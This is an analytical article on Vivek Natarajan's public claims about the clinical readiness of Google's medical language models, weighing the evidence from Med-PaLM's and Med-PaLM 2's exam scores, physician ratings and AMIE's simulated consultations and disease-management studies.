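# Vivek Natarajan's public claims about the safety and readiness of medical language models

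## Natarajan's role and his stated test for clinical readiness

Vivek Natarajan is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He works on medical uses of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate written replies. He led the research behind Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical question-answering models from 2022 and 2023. He and his Google colleague Alan Karthikesalingam also lead work on AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that conducts medical consultations and that Google has rebuilt on successive models. Natarajan says publicly that these systems have come close to expert test-takers on exam questions and have outperformed general practitioners in simulated consultations, but that such results do not make a system ready for patients.

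That second claim concerns clinical readiness, which means having enough evidence of safety and benefit to justify using a system in patients' care, for a stated task and under stated supervision. Nearly everyone agrees that medical AI needs such evidence, but it is hard to decide how much is enough and what to measure it against. Natarajan has said a good deal about both.

Natarajan grew up in India, and his parents wanted him to become a doctor, he said in a Stanford lecture (Natarajan, in *Biomedical Transformers*). In a May 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Google’s Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan*, he said that people in nearby towns and villages had to walk 30 miles in extreme heat or give up a day's wages to see a doctor, and that many never saw one. His 2013 undergraduate thesis was an app for asking a doctor questions, which he said did not work well.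 According to Air Street Press (2026), an investor's publication, he studied at the University of Texas at Austin and then worked at Facebook AI Research, where he led the winning entry in a 2018 contest in answering questions about images. His research at Google also contributed to regulated medical devices in clinical trials, including a breast cancer detection system, according to an older version of Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Vivek Natarajan*.

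Much of the material published under Natarajan's name is weaker evidence of his views than it appears. The *Lancet* paper on AMIE's study with patients in Boston has more than thirty authors. Its wording had to satisfy all of them and the journal's editors, so outsiders can't tell who pressed for a given caveat or boast. Profiles are weaker evidence still. Google Research's *Vivek Natarajan*, an unsigned page written in the third person, describes AMIE as "surpassing primary care physicians" in simulated settings. The page for his 2025 keynote lecture, *Accelerating science and medicine with AI physician-scientists*, contains the same sentence, so the two should count as one source. His current Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health profile, which advertises a course in December 2026, makes no performance claims, but a web editor may have shortened it.

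In interviews, Natarajan speaks in his own words, answers other people's questions, and often says when an opinion is personal. But he is a Google employee discussing Google's work with friendly hosts, and by "we" he usually means the team.

### The test he set out in June 2024

Natarajan gave his fullest account of readiness in *The AI Doctor Can See You Now*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast released on 22 June 2024. The host, Nathan Labenz, interviewed him and Khaled Saab, a colleague who helped build AMIE. At the time, the evidence on AMIE came from written-up cases and from actors playing patients.

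Labenz asked when releasing such a system would become a duty. Natarajan said his team had so far reported advances in capability and had tried to attach the disclaimer that "capability does not mean reliability in the field". To establish that reliability, he said, controlled studies in working clinics would have to show that the systems are "really better than the standard of care", the care patients would ordinarily receive. He said nobody yet had enough data to show this. He did not count viral posts about ChatGPT beating somebody's doctor as evidence, and he doubted that they would convince regulators either.

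Natarajan proposed gathering the data the way drug developers do, starting in the laboratory and moving through phases of trials in people before reaching the market. In this comparison, AMIE's consultations with actors were the laboratory stage. Next, researchers would put the system into real clinics and check whether it was safe, then whether it helped. Good results would let them widen what the system may do, phase by phase. During the safety stage, a doctor would follow each whole conversation, ready to step in immediately, perhaps by telephone, because a wrong answer can have "life and death consequences". The process would take years, though Natarajan hoped for fewer than ten. He said there are "clearly no shortcuts" and thought that trying to take them would set the field back by decades.

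The first step of this argument holds up well. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) includes a supplement comparing doctors and AI systems on clinical reasoning. LLMs matched or beat clinicians on selected tasks, mostly with simulated or written cases, but the supplement concludes that such findings "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care".

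The comparison with drugs gets the order of testing right, since tests should first look for harm under close watch. But AMIE, unlike a drug, keeps changing while trials are under way. Natarajan told Labenz that the team had frozen one version for its study and gone on training afterwards, and that working at Google let it "continuously integrate" improvements in the underlying models. By the time a long trial reports, then, the version in use is a newer one that the trial didn't test. Eric Lehman of OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, raised this worry in South Park Commons' *Future of Medical AI & Search*, a panel discussion that included Natarajan. Lehman said that if regulators insist on ten-year studies, doctors may get Med-PaLM 2 only once Med-PaLM 10 is out. In his June 2024 account, Natarajan does not say how much of the testing a new version must repeat,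 which is an important omission for a system that changes this often.

At other times he compares medical models to self-driving cars. He told Labenz that Waymo's cars came from years of systematic engineering, simulation and investment in safety, and on the panel he spoke of combining simulation with real miles driven under a safety driver. This comparison is a better fit for software that keeps changing. It also implies that proof would come from a growing record of supervised performance rather than one decisive trial. Natarajan has not chosen between the two comparisons.

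In the May 2023 interview, Natarajan suggested that different tasks need different amounts of evidence, a distinction missing from the drug comparison. He expected low-risk uses, such as drafting documentation, to arrive very fast. Uses in which an expert checks the output would first need studies large enough to detect the effects at issue. He was unsure about selling directly to consumers, which he said "could go anywhere".

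Natarajan thinks evidence alone will not bring adoption, because "everything in healthcare moves at the speed of trust". In 2024 he was not certain that the public wanted an AI doctor. He said his mother knew AI mainly as the automated phone line that kept her from reaching a person at an airline. Appropriate trust is a better aim than trust alone, since people may trust a dangerous system or avoid a safe one. The Gradient Podcast's *Vivek Natarajan* (2024), an interview from earlier that June, lists how to bring about "appropriate amounts of trust" among its subjects.

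### Poor countries and the cost of delay

Labenz's question had an argument behind it, roughly as follows.

1. Many people around the world cannot get better medical advice than AMIE could give them today.
2. For them the fair comparison is the care they actually have, and a leading American hospital is beside the point.
3. Care of that quality is not spreading to them, whereas software could.
4. So at some point there is a duty to release the system, even if it is not ten times better than the best doctor.

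Saab admitted he had asked much the same thing when he joined Google. "I just wish it was that simple," he said. Natarajan also answered in steps.

1. Nobody has yet shown that systems like AMIE improve on the standard of care.
2. It is wrong to "dump" untested technology on places that are already behind.
3. Testing for safety requires doctors who can step in immediately.
4. Only well-resourced health systems, which he located in "the Western world", can spare those doctors.
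5. So testing starts there, and wider use follows if the results are good.

Natarajan more or less grants Labenz's second premise. In 2023 he had said that in parts of the world "the standard of care is nothing", and that the technology could do something profound there once researchers had validated it. Labenz's first premise assumes that AMIE is better than nothing. Natarajan answers that nobody knows, and on the evidence of June 2024 he was right. A consultation with an actor shows how well the system questions and diagnoses somebody who is following a script, but not what happens when a farmer with chest pain reads on a phone that the cause is probably muscular and stays at home. Bad advice is worse than no advice if it replaces a trip to the clinic that the patient would otherwise have made.

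Under Natarajan's test, a system must beat the standard of care. Where that standard is close to nothing, a system well short of a good doctor could pass. It would still need a trial, but the lower bar suggests running trials in those places early.

The fourth of Natarajan's five steps is the obstacle, and it is also the weakest. The supervising doctor he describes intervenes by telephone and so could be in another country, though licensing and liability would complicate this. India also has enough clinicians willing to take part in this research. Providers there, along with others in Canada and the United Kingdom, supplied the case scenarios for AMIE's study with actors. Doctors' time is surely scarcer in rural India than in Boston, but a trial needs far fewer doctors than a health service does.

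Testing in rich countries first also doesn't remove the need for trials in poorer regions, and holding those trials second adds years. On the South Park Commons panel, Natarajan complained that medicine too often relies on studies of mostly Western populations, and said that this hurts people. The complaint also applies to AMIE. The Boston study enrolled English-speaking adults who already had an appointment with a clinician within days, so a good result is weak evidence about a patient who speaks another language, has a different set of likely diseases and has no appointment coming.

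If AMIE would help patients, each year of delay means a year of lost help, almost entirely for people without doctors, but if it would harm them, delay protects them. Labenz considers only the possibility that it would help. Natarajan also warns that a public failure could turn people away from later, better systems, a risk Labenz leaves out. He offered no evidence that this damage would last decades, and Lehman gave some evidence against it when he told the panel how surprised he had been that physicians were willing to use ChatGPT despite its mistakes.

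Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that people were surely already asking GPT-4 medical questions, so "the genie is kind of already out of the bottle". While AMIE remains unreleased, a patient with a phone may instead use a general chatbot that nobody has tested for giving medical advice. That is not enough to conclude that Google should have released AMIE in 2024.

 Supervised trials in poor regions, run alongside those in rich ones, would meet the objection to untested technology and cost fewer years.

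### The ambitious claims

Natarajan is cautious about evidence but very confident about where the technology is going. In the same June 2024 interview, he described his team's primary mission as building "medical superintelligence", his term for a widely available system with medical ability beyond that of human doctors. On the South Park Commons panel, he said he expected such a system to arrive. He said the problem was "no longer purely a technical challenge" and that the real questions concerned incentives, adoption and fair distribution.

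Two technical obstacles recur in his interviews. One is hallucination, the production of fluent false statements. "I'm very confident we will solve hallucinations," he told Labenz, moments after Saab had said that the problem kept him up at night and that he did not know whether larger models would fix it. Natarajan gave no date. He mentioned training methods that give feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, but conceded that researchers had not yet mastered them. His prediction should be treated as a well-informed person's hope. Earlier in the conversation, he had described models that estimate their own uncertainty and hand doubtful cases to an expert, which he called "the other missing piece of this puzzle". That idea is more useful for readiness because it would help even if hallucinations never went away.

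The other obstacle is the long tail of rare or unusual cases, which matter collectively but individually have little data. On the panel Natarajan called it "probably the most important problem to solve" for use at scale. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 consultations, a trial of that size will include about one case, from which researchers can learn almost nothing. In simulation, they can present the condition as often as they like. His team automatically scores simulated consultations on about 60 measures, and the number of consultations can reach hundreds of millions.

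Simulated conversations make good sense for training a system, but they are weaker evidence of safety because, as Saab describes AMIE's first version, one model played the patient, the doctor and the critic who judged the conversation. If that model is wrong about a rare disease, the simulated patient will have the wrong symptoms and the critic may approve the wrong diagnosis. Only real cases can expose the error, and these are scarce for rare diseases.

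In an interview released on 6 May 2026, WHOOP Podcast's *How AI Is Shaping the Future of Medicine with Vivek Natarajan* (2026), Natarajan suggested that a doctor who now cares for a hundred patients might, "maybe with the help of AI", care for 10,000. The quotation comes from the written version, WHOOP's *Optimization in healthcare, with Vivek Natarajan*. WHOOP, which makes wearable health trackers, cut his sentence in two places and itself called the number "aspirational". The starting figure is odd, since many general doctors already have far more than a hundred patients on their lists. The remark is therefore a hedged illustration rather than a forecast.

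If one doctor were responsible for 10,000 patients, and each patient had one 20-minute AI consultation a year, watching every consultation would take the doctor more than 3,300 hours, against a working year of about 2,000. The doctor therefore could not follow every conversation from beginning to end, as the supervisor of June 2024 does. The doctor would see only the cases that the system passes on, and patients' safety would depend on its passing on the right ones. That ability needs its own test. A trial in which a doctor watches every conversation can test it only if the researchers also record which cases the system would have passed on by itself.

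### Whether the bar has moved

In June 2024, Natarajan said a system had to beat the standard of care. On the South Park Commons panel, he set a test that sounds easier. He said humans must clear a certain bar to practice medicine, and AI "should meet roughly the same bar". He objected that many people expect perfection from AI and will not forgive a single mistake. This brought him closer to Labenz, who had complained that society wants machines to be ten times safer than people.

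The published panel discussion is undated. The moderator refers to "2014 to 2024, before we jump to 2025", which suggests early 2025, but at one point he also speaks as if the year were 2023. The panel therefore probably took place after the podcast.

The two tests can be partly reconciled. The June 2024 test compares the care patients get with the system to the care they get without it, while the panel's test compares the system's competence with a doctor's. If patients at a clinic wait three weeks, a system that makes as many mistakes as the clinic's doctors but answers the same day could leave those patients better off than they are now, and so pass both tests. Natarajan also kept his demand for trials, telling the panel that the field needs "rigorous evidence" of benefit, gathered by medicine's gold standards.

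The reconciliation fails for a patient who can see a good doctor this afternoon. An equally good machine offers that patient little except perhaps a lower price, and in that case the June 2024 bar is stricter. The choice of bar also changes the trial. To show that a system is better, researchers must find a difference in its favor. If they only need to show that it is roughly as good, they must decide in advance how much worse it could be and then show that any shortfall is smaller. Natarajan did not say how large a shortfall "roughly" allows, and accepting one extra missed heart attack per hundred patients is very different from accepting one per hundred thousand.

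Heejin Jeong, a former Waymo engineer on the panel, also pointed out that a machine and a human may both be right 98% of the time yet fail on different cases. Natarajan replied that developers should aim for the best outcomes and need not imitate human reasoning. That is reasonable, but equal accuracy does not make the two equally safe. Doctors' mistakes vary, and a second doctor often catches what the first one missed. A single model in wide use can repeat one mistake with every patient who describes the same symptoms, until somebody notices. Licensing boards judge doctors one at a time, and one weak doctor can do only limited harm. A system that millions of people consult should probably face a stricter standard, which is a reason to prefer what Natarajan said in June 2024 to what he told the panel.

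## The claim of expert-level performance on exams and written answers

Natarajan first became widely known for language models' scores on medical exams. His Google Research profile calls him the lead researcher behind "the first AI systems to obtain passing and expert level scores" on US medical licensing questions. Med-PaLM is credited with the passing score and Med-PaLM 2 with the expert-level score. Air Street Press repeats both claims in almost the same words, so it adds no support for them. Natarajan co-led both papers with Karthikesalingam, and Shekoofeh Azizi was also a co-lead on the second. Karan Singhal is the first author of both. The papers provide better support for the passing claim than for the expert-level claim.

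### The exam scores

Both claims rest on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient, such as a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur, and asks for the most likely cause. The model picks one of four or five options, and its score is the percentage of the 1,273 test questions where its pick matches the answer key. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. A model gets no credit for good reasoning, and a mistake that would kill the patient counts the same as one about a harmless rash.

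Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, reported 67.6% on the four-option questions. That beat the previous best by more than 17 points and exceeded the usual pass mark of about 60%. The score on the harder five-option version was 62.0%. Both scores belong to Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model that the team later adapted into Med-PaLM to improve its long written answers. Google Research's project page, *Med-PaLM*, however, credits Med-PaLM with the 67.6%.

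Med-PaLM was probably the first model to pass, as Google claims. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) also reports a passing score, 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. That paper first appeared five months before Google's, but its current abstract also covers a model from 2023, so Liévin's team may have added the passing score later. Singhal's team cite the paper but give 50.3% as the previous best score.

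*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, an improvement of "over 19%" on Med-PaLM. That improvement is in percentage points, measured from a Med-PaLM score of 67.2%. Google's page lists Med-PaLM's score as 67.6%, which makes the improvement 18.9 points, a trivial difference.

The 86.5% score came from a variant of Med-PaLM 2 trained only on MedQA's practice questions. The main model, which wrote the long answers that physicians later rated, scored 85.4%, and it needed a computation-heavy procedure called ensemble refinement to do so. For each question, the model first generated 11 explanations with answers. It then took all 11 as input and generated 33 revised answers, and the most common one counted as its final answer. When the main model answered each question only once, with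 a few sample questions as a guide, it scored 79.7%. A month after Google announced Med-PaLM 2, other researchers published a score of 86.1% for an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4, only about five correct answers fewer than the 86.5% variant.

The Med-PaLM paper also reports an early test of having a model pass doubtful cases to an expert, an idea Natarajan later called a missing piece of the puzzle. The team had Flan-PaLM answer each MedQA question 41 times and used agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. When they withheld the least certain 45% of questions, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. The method worked, but at that threshold an expert would have had to answer nearly half the questions, and the model would still have got more than one in six of the others wrong.

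### What "expert level" meant

Google Research states that Med-PaLM 2 was the first system to reach "human expert level" on these questions, but gives no score for the human experts. According to The Decoder's *Google's medical language model Med-PaLM 2 passes exam questions* (2023), Google tied the phrase to accuracy above 85%. That threshold is hard to interpret without doctors' scores on the same questions. The main text of the Med-PaLM 2 paper gives no doctors' score on MedQA either, though it gives a human score of 78% on a different test about research abstracts. The paper's title is also more modest than Natarajan's profile, describing work "towards" expert level. The journal version, Singhal, Tu and colleagues' *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (2025), kept that wording.

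*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a later paper by researchers outside Google, uses 87% as the human-expert baseline for MedQA. Med-PaLM 2 fell short of that baseline by about six questions, well within the margin of error, so "close to expert test-takers" is a fair description of the result. The result does not yet show how the model compares with expert doctors, who also have to work out what the question is.

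### MedQA in 2026

Med-PaLM 2's score is now ordinary. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models, excluding Claude and Gemini, on the MedQA questions, and scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%. The weakest model roughly matched Google's record from 2022. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which Gemini reached 97.4%. Scores that high make it hard to use the exam to distinguish a good system from a better one.

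The study that EMARKETER describes also included open-ended health conversations, a more realistic task than the exam, and the system with the highest exam score did not lead there. GPT led with 88.0%, ahead of Gemini with 79.3%. OpenEvidence, the search tool for doctors, scored 89.6% on the exam and 62.6% on the conversations, but the two tests use different scoring, so the size of the drop means little.

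Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer options, had each model write its own answer, and used another model to judge whether it matched the answer key. Average accuracy across their benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Google's two openly available medical models, both called MedGemma, had the largest drops. This is a serious objection to treating exam scores as clinical ability, because patients do not come with a list of possible answers.

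The drop somewhat overstates the problem. One question from an Indian exam set in their study asks which "of the following" ultrasound findings has the strongest link to an abnormal number of chromosomes. With the list hidden, a model could name a real warning sign that isn't on it and lose the point. But awkward wording like this probably doesn't account for a fall of more than 30 points.

Memorization looks like a smaller problem. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options, the strongest could reconstruct about one question in four, which suggests that those questions were in their training data. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. Google's team had also checked Med-PaLM 2's training data and found long stretches of matching text for only 12 of the 1,273 questions.

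Natarajan criticizes benchmarks too, but for nearly the opposite reason. In a June 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that they were "no longer keeping pace with capabilities advancements". He gave the example of a 0.6% gain on a standard test, which he said reflects only a tiny fraction of what a new system can do. So he thinks benchmarks understate models' abilities, while Nananukul and Kejriwal show how they can overstate them. Both can be right, because a test near its ceiling cannot measure new abilities, and a model can still earn credit on it for recognizing an answer that it could not have produced.

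Natarajan also said the team relied on the exam to "capture the imagination of the public". A famous exam can attract public attention, but it is less useful for predicting how a system will perform in a clinic. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) makes much the same criticism and proposes testing models on clinicians' actual work, such as planning treatment, writing up visits and explaining things to patients. Google's own Med-PaLM paper calls multiple-choice questions "inherently easier" than drawing information out of a patient.

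### Physicians' ratings of written answers

Both Google teams also had people judge long written answers, which is better evidence because the model has to produce the answer itself. For Med-PaLM, they chose 140 questions of the kind ordinary people ask, mostly from common web searches, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians each answered them. Nine other clinicians, from the US, the UK and India, rated the answers without knowing their source, and five people in India with no medical background judged how helpful the answers were. Only one clinician and one lay person rated each answer.

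Med-PaLM differed from Flan-PaLM by a light form of extra training on 65 questions with exemplary answers from clinicians. Singhal and colleagues report these results:

| Raters' judgment of the answer | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
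| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Contains biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Is helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The extra training improved results on every measure except incorrect content, which became slightly more common. Raters found it in roughly 26 of Med-PaLM's 140 answers and in two of the clinicians' answers. The team attributes the increase to Med-PaLM learning to give more detailed answers, which left out less but contained more errors. A reader with no medical training is unlikely to spot the errors.

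The near tie on harm is fragile because it amounts to about eight answers on each side, and the researchers call the harm ratings subjective estimates. The preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians, which put the model slightly ahead, but the journal version has it slightly behind. In both versions, the researchers conclude that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians".

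The team recruited 15 physicians to rate Med-PaLM 2's answers. The same 140 questions were too few to distinguish the model's answers from those written by physicians, so the team moved to 1,066 questions and showed raters two unlabeled answers side by side. Raters chose the better answer on nine scales, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, demographic bias, and the likelihood and severity of harm. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the physicians' on eight of the nine. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, which had also been Med-PaLM's weakness. On medical consensus, for example, raters chose the model's answer 72.9% of the time.

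The result is real, but it overstates the model's advantage over physicians. On the smaller question set, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, while the physicians' was about 338. Raters looking for omissions will tend to favor the longer answer, and the researchers acknowledge that length may have helped. The physicians had unlimited time and reference books, but no particular patient to write for and no examples of good answers. They would surely have written more if they had known they were competing on completeness.

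The 2025 journal version adds a small pilot that comes closer to comparing the model with experts. Its 20 questions came from Stanford specialists who had needed help with real cases. Med-PaLM 2, this time using Google search, answered them, as did generalists and specialists. Specialist raters preferred the model's answers to the generalists' 65% of the time, while generalist raters showed little preference between the two. Both groups of raters preferred the specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time.

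The paper's abstract adds that raters judged Med-PaLM 2 "to be as safe as physician answers". Specialist raters found 17 of the model's 20 answers harmless, compared with 19 of the generalist physicians' answers and 18 of the specialists'. With only 20 questions, those counts are consistent both with equal safety and with the model giving harmful answers several times as often as generalists do.

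### Tests for bias and unequal treatment

To evaluate Med-PaLM, clinicians judged, yes or no, whether each answer contained anything inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular group of patients. The instructions gave the example of an answer "applicable only to patients of a particular sex". The model's answers did slightly better than those written by clinicians, by about one answer in 140. Most of the questions did not indicate who the patient was, so there was little opportunity for bias to appear. The researchers say this approach "does not serve as a comprehensive assessment" of fairness.

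The Med-PaLM 2 team tried harder to provoke bad answers by writing 240 adversarial questions. Of these, 58 covered general topics such as drug use, suicide and medical misinformation, and 182 covered health equity, including insurance, access to hospitals and living conditions. One topic was racial bias in the formulas doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some of these formulas adjusted for race, which could make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they were. A model trained on older medical texts might repeat the adjustment.

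Physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the adversarial questions as carrying a low risk of harm, up from 79.4% for Med-PaLM. No doctors answered these questions, so the result shows improvement over the older model but not whether Med-PaLM 2 treats patients as fairly as a doctor would.

Unequal treatment is also hard to detect in this way. If two patients with the same symptoms get different advice, a rater who sees only one of the answers cannot notice the difference. Researchers would have to ask the same question twice, changing only the patient's sex or race. Singhal and colleagues suggest this as future research in the Med-PaLM paper.

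According to Singhal and colleagues, the 182 equity questions became public with *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), as part of a collection called EquityMedQA. The paper's first author, Stephen Pfohl, also co-authored both Med-PaLM papers. Many of the questions only imply a request for medical advice, much as real messages do. Other researchers can now use them to test newer models, which is more useful than another comparison with Med-PaLM.

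### The papers' own limits on clinical use

Neither paper presents its model as ready for patients. In 2023 the Med-PaLM team wrote that "many limitations must be overcome before these models become viable" in clinical applications. They warned that a model used to diagnose or treat illness could do far more harm than one used to look up information. The 2025 paper calls for further validation. Its team kept the model's code and weights private, partly because of "the safety implications of unmonitored use" and partly for commercial reasons.

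Google went further commercially, using Med-PaLM 2 in MedLM, a family of healthcare models it offered to Google Cloud customers for tasks such as drafting summaries and answering medical questions. Drafting is the sort of low-risk use Natarajan had expected to arrive quickly. Answering medical questions is riskier, and how much riskier depends on who reads the answer and whether a clinician checks it first.

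All of these tests were also limited to one question and one answer. Someone who asks whether a symptom is serious may first need to be asked about their medical history, since the answer depends on it. Singhal and colleagues made this point in 2023, adding that they had not tested conversations of more than one turn. Natarajan's team later built AMIE for that kind of conversation.

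## The claim of surpassing physicians in simulated consultations

According to an older version of Natarajan's Harvard profile, AMIE "surpassed Primary Care Physicians on multiple axes" of diagnostic conversation, meaning rating scales for qualities such as empathy or the choice of tests. The comparison comes, according to the profile, from a randomized study in the style of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a medical exam in which candidates interview actors playing patients. The claim is accurate as worded there and misleads only when someone repeats it without mentioning the actors.

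*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) appeared in *Nature*, with Natarajan as the last of 26 authors. In a 2024 preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, AMIE scored higher than physicians on 52 of 58 scales across 149 cases. In the journal version, it scored higher on 55 of 58 across 159 cases.

### The experiment with actors

Exam laboratories in Canada and India prepared the scripts for most of the 159 imaginary patients, and 14 scripts came from sample papers for a British exam. Each script gave the patient's symptoms, history and correct diagnosis. The cases included heart, lung, digestive and neurological disease, but no children or psychiatric conditions.

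An actor played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 PCPs from Canada or India, in random order. The actor was not told which one they were chatting with, and both AMIE and the doctors were instructed not to reveal it. Each chat lasted up to 20 minutes. The actor then rated the conversation on 26 scales. AMIE and the doctor each filled in a form with a care plan and a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Three specialists in the relevant field read the transcripts and forms without knowing whose they were and rated them on 32 more scales.

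AMIE did significantly better on 25 of the actors' scales and 30 of the specialists'. The three ties were on acknowledging mistakes, avoiding made-up information, and judging correctly whether the patient needed to see somebody in person or by video. The last two bear more directly on safety than most of the scales where AMIE did better.

AMIE also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than the doctors did. It kept its lead no matter how far down the lists the specialists looked, though it had some advantage further down because it always listed ten conditions and the doctors listed about five on average.

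To find out why AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, Tu and colleagues had it diagnose the same patients from the doctors' chats. It was about as accurate as it had been with its own chats. The doctors had evidently asked good enough questions, and AMIE's advantage came from what it concluded from the answers. A doctor could therefore hold the conversation and let AMIE suggest diagnoses from the transcript. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) had similarly introduced the system, in *AMIE*, as a possible partner for clinicians as well as patients.

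Most of the 55 scales concern communication and empathy, and all of them rate the same 318 conversations, so a rater who liked AMIE's manner could score it higher on many scales. The number of scales is therefore less impressive than it sounds. AMIE's replies were also much longer and better organized than the doctors', which Tu and colleagues suggest may have looked like extra time and care. Length may have helped Med-PaLM 2 in the same way.

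### Text chat and the choice of cases

Doctors mostly consult in person, by telephone or by video, and use text for things like prescription refills and test results. The primary care physicians in the study had two practice sessions with the chat system, while each round of AMIE's training used 11,686 simulated text consultations. Tu and colleagues write that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice", and that the lack of voice and body language may have put the doctors at an unfair disadvantage. They add that the doctors might have done better after a proper training program.

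The text-chat format weakens the empathy result more than the diagnostic one. A warm doctor can easily seem curt when typing under time pressure, so the empathy scores are probably a poor guide to how the same doctors come across in a clinic. But AMIE reached better diagnoses from the doctors' own chats, so the chats must have contained enough information, and the format is a weaker explanation for the diagnoses the doctors missed.

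The choice of cases is a bigger problem for the diagnostic result. Only 13 of the 159 patients had no new disease to find, whereas much of a general doctor's work is ruling disease out. A system that is quick to diagnose disease would do well on these cases but could send healthy people for needless tests. AMIE still did better than the physicians in the ten cases written to test this, but ten are too few to be conclusive.

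The experiment also could not show whether AMIE treats different groups of patients equally well. In separate tests with patients played by AI, its diagnoses were worse when the patient had poor English. This is a concern because AMIE's makers hope to reach people with little access to doctors.

### Managing disease over several visits

Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested whether AMIE could choose tests and treatments, as well as diagnose, and adjust them as a patient's condition changed. Natarajan is one of the 20 authors of the study, which was published in *Nature* in June 2026. Actors played each of 100 patients twice, over three visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 PCPs. Specialists again rated the results without knowing whose they were. Both AMIE and the PCPs could consult a library of 627 British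 clinical guidelines.

The paper's overall finding is that AMIE was "non-inferior" to the doctors. That term normally means that researchers set an acceptable shortfall in advance, but the paper's statistical section describes tests for differences and gives no such margin. Here, "non-inferior" means that the doctors did not score significantly higher on any scale.

The results could have supported a bolder headline. Specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, against 72% for the doctors, and AMIE stayed ahead at the next two visits. The largest gap was in precision, with specialists finding 96% of AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough at the first visit, compared with 62% of the doctors'. AMIE's treatments also followed the guidelines more often, with 97% doing so at the last visit, compared with 79% of the doctors'.

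Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, wrote on Google's blog that AMIE "matched clinicians in overall management reasoning" and separately reported its higher scores for precision and guideline use. That is a better summary than "AMIE beat doctors", because when raters scored AMIE and the clinicians on ten broader management skills, about half of the comparisons were ties. AMIE won most of the rest, but the setting favored it on the measures where its lead was largest.

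A precise plan, for example, names the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days, while a vague one just says to prescribe an antibiotic. The doctors in the study typed their plans into a blank form. In many clinics they would use ordering software that fills in standard doses, so some of the details they left out are ones they seldom have to write.

The guideline scores have a similar weakness. The guidelines were British, while the doctors came from Canada and India. The doctors could read the guidelines for as long as they liked after each chat, but a doctor who learned different rules is still at a disadvantage against a system built to search the British ones. Following guidelines closely also isn't always better care. Liévin and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do.

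The visits were only a day or two apart, although the simulated cases ran over weeks or months. This helped the doctors, who had less time to forget details than they would in practice.

A model can match doctors and still perform fairly badly. The team wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines and had pharmacists check them. On the harder questions, with drug information available to both sides, AMIE got 57.9% right and the doctors 47.8%. The team had picked questions that a Google model could not answer without that information, so the set is harder than everyday prescribing. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as AMIE when given the drug labels. The tested version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, and much of the benefit of its special design seems to shrink as the underlying models improve.

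The paper concludes that AMIE is "not ready for real-world translation".

### Specialist cases

Natarajan combines boasts and caveats most clearly in a December 2024 Google blog post, *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024). Only he and Karthikesalingam signed it, so it is closer to his own words than any of the papers. They repeated the preprint's score of 52 out of 58 but attributed it to "limited simulations", then presented two studies of specialist care.

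The first study used test reports from 204 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. AMIE and three general cardiologists each wrote assessments, and heart specialists at Stanford compared them blind. The specialists preferred AMIE's assessments on five of ten measures and rated the two about equal on the rest. In the second study, AMIE planned treatment for 50 invented breast cancer patients. It did better than trainees and junior oncologists but worse than fully qualified ones. The post reports both results in the same sentence.

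The post's summary is less careful. It describes "progress nearing the diagnostic and treatment plan quality of subspecialists" in both fields. But AMIE was compared with general cardiologists in one study, and the most senior doctors it was compared with in the other were general oncologists. The cardiology subspecialists served only as judges, and scoring higher than general cardiologists would not show that AMIE was close to the subspecialists' level.

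The post also reported that seeing AMIE's answer improved the cardiologists' work in 63.7% of cases and made it worse in 3.4%. The cardiologists assessed each patient, then revised their answers two months later with AMIE's answers in view. People often improve their work on a second look, and no group revised without AMIE, so how much of the improvement came from AMIE is unknown.

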